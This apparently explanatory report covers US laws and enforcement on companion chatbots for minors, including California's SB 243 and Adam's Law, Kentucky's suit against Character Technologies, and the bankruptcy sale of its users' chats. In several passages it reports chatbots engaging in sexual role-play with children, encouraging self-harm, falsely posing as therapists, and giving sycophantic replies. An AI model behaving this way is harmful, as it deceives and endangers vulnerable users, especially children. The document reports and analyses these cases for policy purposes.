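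An operator that finds a child at real and immediate risk of self-harm or suicide must either alert a parent with a linked account or put the child directly in touch with a crisis line. Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents, but the law's text allows them to choose the crisis line instead. Once operators know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, they must notify a parent if practicable.

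Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must also assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified one. This law brings back independent audits, which SB 243 lacks, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers many smaller companion apps.

Lawmakers weakened the bill as they revised it. CalMatters (2026) summaries of successive versions show that they removed the possibility of punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors. Auditors would originally have sent their reports to the attorney general, who now receives a summary from the operator and can request the full report only for cause. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, Children Now and Encode wanted it stronger, while trade associations led by the California Chamber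 of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers reduced the burden of compliance. TechNet, another industry group, worried about its overlap with SB 243.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties end when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacements don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, apparently neither law will require operators to send minors break reminders or limit sexual content, although the suicide protocol and the general notice about AI will remain.

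| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243, except for annual reports |
| 1 January 2027 | End of SB 243's duties towards known minors; Adam's Law's requirement to determine age or protect everyone |
| 1 July 2027 | SB 243's annual reports; most of Adam's Law's protections for children |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general to set up a public complaints system |
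| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for existing chatbots' first independent audits |

Adam's Law also changes what families can recover. A child must have suffered actual harm, emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and there is no $1,000 minimum per violation. Families may therefore find it harder to sue over a missed safeguard in 2028 than in 2026. However, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

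As of December 2026, nobody appears to have filed a case under SB 243, and no company appears to have challenged either chatbot law in court. But in early November, Meta, Google and TikTok sued over AB 1709, which Newsom signed with Adam's Law and which restricts "addictive" social media features for users under 16. They argue that it violates the First Amendment, according to *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026). If they win, a chatbot company could try the same argument against the time limits in Adam's Law.

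### Other states

New York's companion chatbot law, which also addresses conversations about suicide, took effect on 5 November 2025, eight weeks before California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 243 was the first such law with protections designed for minors. The National Law Review describes California as the first state to combine safety requirements for companion chatbots with a private right of action.

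Many states followed California in 2026. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills about chatbots by August. She lists Oregon, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Washington and Iowa among the states that handle suicidal conversations similarly to California. Colorado's law prohibits keeping users engaged with rewards at unpredictable intervals, and requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Its draft rules would accept largely the same age estimation methods as California's, according to Eichen and Leong, so a company may be able to use one system for both states.

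### The argument over state regulation

Ambrose wrote her report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that has become one of the main critics of these laws. She supports some regulation and praises SB 243's crisis referrals and reports. She objects to the three-hour reminder because streaming services can decide whether to ask viewers if they are still watching. She also argues that users ignore most warnings and that children can avoid time limits by opening another account or borrowing a parent's.

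More broadly, she worries that dozens of different state laws will complicate compliance without making children much safer. Bills that fail to distinguish companions from general-purpose chatbots would also impose rules about emotional attachment on products that pose little risk of it. ITIF had also warned in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* that bans would deprive young people of support when they have nobody else to talk to.

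Ambrose particularly objects to age checks. Users can lie when asked their age, while checking identity documents takes away adults' privacy and excludes people without documents. She would prefer a "child flag" that parents can set once on a device and that apps must respect. California's age signal is quite similar. The main difference is that the operating system collects an age from every user, whereas her flag would be optional. Her privacy objection applies more strongly to websites, whose operators may have to ask for a face scan or an identity document.

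She is less persuasive on flattery. She cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and concludes that removing the flattery would remove much of the appeal. But when people like a product that misleads them, that is also a reason to regulate it, especially if the users are children.

Brookings makes the opposite case by comparing companions with medicines and medical devices. A new drug takes about nine years to reach the market and a device about seven, because companies must first test them for safety and effectiveness. Regulators can also withdraw a product that proves harmful. Brookings argues that if companions threaten children's health, governments should be willing to use equally strong measures, including a ban for minors.

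Ambrose answers this kind of argument by saying that research has shown clear harm from cigarettes and underage drinking but no harm of similar size from chatbots. She is right about the present evidence, and Brookings itself says that studies of companions are only beginning to appear. However, drug regulators require manufacturers to provide evidence of safety first, rather than waiting for proof of harm. SB 243 requires no testing before release. Adam's Law moves closer to the medical model with its risk assessments, but companies write these themselves and don't need a regulator's approval.

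Virginia's legislative staff took a position between the two in the Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). They accept that the science is still developing, but recommend legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies have not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily. They also want laws to produce the information that researchers lack, which is a good reason to value even SB 243's limited reports.

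### Whether federal law could override it

President Donald Trump issued an executive order in late 2025 to try to stop states from regulating AI. Six months later, states were increasingly doing so anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 243 remains in force.

Congress could override SB 243, and three proposals in 2026 would have blocked at least some state AI laws. A draft federal bill in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 243 regulates how companies offer chatbots to the public, so that bill might not have suspended it. The same month, the White House was negotiating a broader deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass federal rules on children's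 online safety and age verification, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

None of these proposals appears to have become law by December 2026. Unless Congress made an exception for child safety, the two broader ones could override both SB 243 and Adam's Law, and families in California could lose their right to sue under either.

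## What state attorneys general have done

State attorneys general can act against chatbot companies without a law like SB 243, because every state has a general consumer-protection law that they can enforce against businesses that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. Attorneys general have warned chatbot companies, investigated them and sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. When Character Technologies went bankrupt in October 2026, they went to court to stop it from selling its users' private conversations.

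Lawmakers wrote most consumer-protection laws long before chatbots existed. If Congress blocks state AI laws, these older laws might survive, depending on the wording.

### Warnings

On 25 August 2025, about two weeks before the FTC's orders, 44 attorneys general from both parties wrote to AI companies about reports of chatbots having sexual conversations with children. Kwame Raoul of Illinois helped lead the group. According to *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2025), they were responding to revelations from internal Meta documents that the company had approved chatbots engaging in sexualised role-play with children as young as eight. The letter also went to Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI, and to the makers of companion apps such as Chai, Nomi and Replika.

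In their letter, the attorneys general told the companies to stop hurting children. The letter isn't binding, but each attorney general who signed it can investigate and sue in their own state. The warning also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about the problem. That can affect penalties, because some laws, including Kentucky's, punish wilful violations.

Illinois didn't list Character Technologies among the recipients of the first letter, but the company did receive the second, which 42 attorneys general sent in December 2025. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office described incidents of self-harm, violence and mental health struggles, particularly among vulnerable people. The attorneys general wanted better safeguards against sycophantic and "delusional" replies, which can also harm adults. This partly addresses Matthew Raine's concern about young adults.

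### Investigations

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton took an early interest in Character.AI, investigating it and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, over minors' privacy and safety. According to his office, he relied on two state laws. Neither is specifically about chatbots. The SCOPE Act prohibits digital services from sharing or selling a minor's personal information without a parent's permission, and requires them to give parents tools to control privacy settings. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act has strict rules on notice and consent.

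In August 2025 Paxton investigated Character.AI again, along with Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for creating custom chatbots. This inquiry was about data privacy and chatbots that pose as mental health professionals. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Kentucky Attorney General's Office cites a TechCrunch report that Paxton had accused both companies of misleading children with claims about mental health.

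A false claim to be a therapist fits easily into consumer-protection law, because pretending to have a qualification is a familiar kind of deception. The companies' best defence is probably that they tell users the characters aren't real. In December 2024, Character.AI strengthened its disclaimers on characters called "therapist" or "doctor" rather than ban them. But if a chatbot then claims to be a real professional, a court would have to decide whether a teenager was more likely to believe the disclaimer or the chatbot.

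Paxton's inquiries had not led to a lawsuit over chatbot harm by January 2026, when Kentucky became the first state to bring one. Kentucky based part of its complaint on internal documents that Character Technologies had given the state during an investigation.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

By the time Kentucky sued, Character.AI had changed its rules for minors several times. In October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia sued, the company announced a notification after an hour of use and a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line. Two months later it limited which characters minors could talk to. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of how long their children spent on the app and which characters they talked to most. The summary did not include what was said in the chats, and journalists found that a child could avoid it by changing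 the email address on the account.

The company went much further on 29 October 2025, six weeks after the Senate hearing. It announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, and would limit their time on the app until then. Minors could still make videos and use Stories, a feature in which they set up a scenario between characters. The company also began introducing age assurance. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella reported for Newsweek that the company described the changes as "extraordinary steps" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers".

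The ban was stricter than anything in SB 243, and close to what Garcia and Robbie Torney had asked Congress to require. Kentucky called it inadequate because children could evade it by entering a false birth date, Stories still contained explicit relationships and violence, and the company could reverse a voluntary policy at any time. On the first point, Kentucky cited a December 2025 *60 Minutes* report in which researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide help message to continue chatting. The test showed that the age check could fail, but did not measure how many children got past it.

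### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state.

The central claim is that the company deceived the public about safety. In early 2024 its website promised that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Shazeer had predicted a year earlier that the product would be very helpful to lonely or depressed people. Kentucky alleges that the chatbots exposed minors to sexual role-play and encouraged self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and that the company never warned consumers of these risks.

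Kentucky's approach has an advantage over the families' lawsuits because the state can win by proving that the company was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular child's death. Companies often argue in response that general statements about caring for safety are too vague to mislead anyone. That argument would be weaker against the allegation that the company hid specific dangers it knew about.

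Three more claims concern children's data. Kentucky alleges that the company collected what children confided to its chatbots, without proper parental consent, and used it to improve its AI model and earn subscription revenue. One claim relies on a state data protection law that had taken effect only a week earlier, so Kentucky asks there for an order about future conduct rather than penalties for past conduct. The fifth claim, unjust enrichment, would make the defendants hand over profits from unlawful conduct.

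Kentucky also wants to hold the founders personally responsible. Both had worked on conversational AI at Google, which declined to release it to the public. Kentucky argues that they therefore knew the dangers when they launched Character.AI in September 2022. It quotes an interview in which Shazeer said he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". He also said in that interview that Google was cautious because large companies worry about products that can say anything. The interview is better evidence that he was in a hurry than that he knew the product would harm children.

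In its complaint, Kentucky anticipates a defence based on Section 230, the immunity that Carrie Goldberg complained about to Ruiz, and argues that a chatbot's messages come from the company's own system, not from its users. The state also makes no claim under federal law, which should help it keep the case in a Kentucky court.

Kentucky redacted the internal figures from its public complaint. It blacked out whole paragraphs, some apparently about the number and ages of users, because state law and a confidentiality agreement with the company restrict what it can disclose. The state told the court that publishing such material could make other companies reluctant to cooperate with investigations, but it reserved the right to challenge the redactions later. The remaining figures, including more than 20 million monthly users and over 2 billion minutes of chat a month, come from websites and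 the press. They show that the product was popular but not how often it harmed anyone.

Kentucky is asking for a jury trial, an order to stop the unlawful practices, and $2,000 for each wilful violation. If the court counted each affected child as one wilful violation, the penalties for 10,000 children would total $20 million.

The company said it was reviewing the allegations and that user safety was its highest priority, according to LegalReader. It also said it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chat for minors. The ban may well go further than the law requires, but it doesn't address the claim that the company misled parents for the previous three years.

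The case doesn't appear to have reached a judgment by December 2026. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Kentucky could therefore still seek an order against Character Technologies, although it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy. The pause doesn't normally protect a company's founders.

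In May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) suggested that the case might start a wave of enforcement, and reported that some companies were already changing their practices to prepare for investigations.

### The bankruptcy and the chat records

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell or license essentially everything it owned, free of other people's claims as far as the law allowed. This could cause difficulties for Kentucky, which had asked for an order that would also bind the company's successors.

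The company had already chosen Disney as the opening bidder, or "stalking horse", whose offer sets a minimum price for some of the assets. A year earlier Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters from the app, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative.

On 14 October, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, Jones (2026) quotes an example from the notice in which a chatbot posing as a therapist told two consumer groups testing it that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

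The states objected to the auction rules on 23 October, but Judge Brendan Shannon approved a set of rules on 4 November. Ten days later, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app and its user data. The bidder offered $10 million and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Shannon would approve the bidder only if the company disclosed the backer's identity. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

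On 20 November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the number of US accounts involved at more than 21 million, including over 2.1 million that belonged to registered minors. The buyer would get users' chats, their IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to people it flagged. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises California's press release. The buyer could therefore connect a confession to the account of the person who made it.

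In 2025, the FTC asked companies who could see or buy their users' conversations. A year later, a bankruptcy court was deciding that question.

### The promise not to sell

The states rely on Character.AI's privacy policy, in which the company promised users that it did not sell personal information. Under bankruptcy law, a company whose policy forbids it to transfer personal information can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves the sale after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on how the sale would affect users.

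Lucy Thomson became ombudsman in this case on 18 November. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said the court ordered the appointment after the states' warning in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The law might have required an ombudsman even without the warning.

Character.AI argues that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says a new owner is taking over the whole platform and that user information has to be transferred so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Many adult users would probably want that. But a user who relied on the promise may have been worried about who could read the chats, and a change of owner affects that even if the app keeps running. The states also complained that the original deal didn't require the buyer to protect the data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield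 Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

The attorneys general asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and the AI models the company had trained on it. Character.AI has acknowledged that it uses conversations for training, and Jones explains that a model can retain personal information that someone may later extract. Deleting a child's chats therefore might not remove everything the company took from them. Garcia's lawsuit was settled and dismissed in October 2026, but Jones points out that nobody has established whether the company still has her son's conversations or used them to train its models.

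The states cite two earlier FTC cases. In 2022 the FTC obtained an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with information they had collected from children under 13. A similar order against Everalbum, a photo app, covered models built with users' biometric data. These cases help the states, but the FTC brought them to punish and correct unlawful data collection. A bankruptcy judge also has to consider the company's creditors, and the models may be among its most valuable assets. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where its training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are good enough, Shannon could use them to decide which models are affected.

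### The auction

The auction took place on 1 December as planned. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, more than three times the cash in its opening offer. The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million.

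The following day, the company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. This was the most important change for the states. Character.AI gave no reason for the exclusion, which came less than two weeks after the attorneys general objected. Their pressure may well have contributed, but the ombudsman and the bad publicity could also have had an effect.

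By the states' figures, the exclusion would cover about a tenth of the US accounts. It can protect only children the company has identified as minors. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would presumably count as an adult, so the buyer could receive the chats of children who got past the age check. It is also unclear what will happen to conversations that a user who is now 18 had at 16. The sale still includes the AI models, although the states wanted to exclude those trained on sensitive data.

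Character.AI says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. Shannon could make this commitment a condition of the sale, but as of 5 December 2026 he had not ruled on it. He is due to hear arguments on 7 and 8 December. The company hopes to complete both sales around the end of the month.

A recent case suggests that the states may not be able to block the sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, some states opposed the sale of its business and customers' data. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered their objections and a privacy ombudsman's recommendations, and approved the sale. Other states had negotiated conditions with the company and the buyer. Even if Shannon lets the sale go ahead, attorneys general might obtain similar terms for Character.AI's users, such as limits on how the new owner can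 use old conversations.
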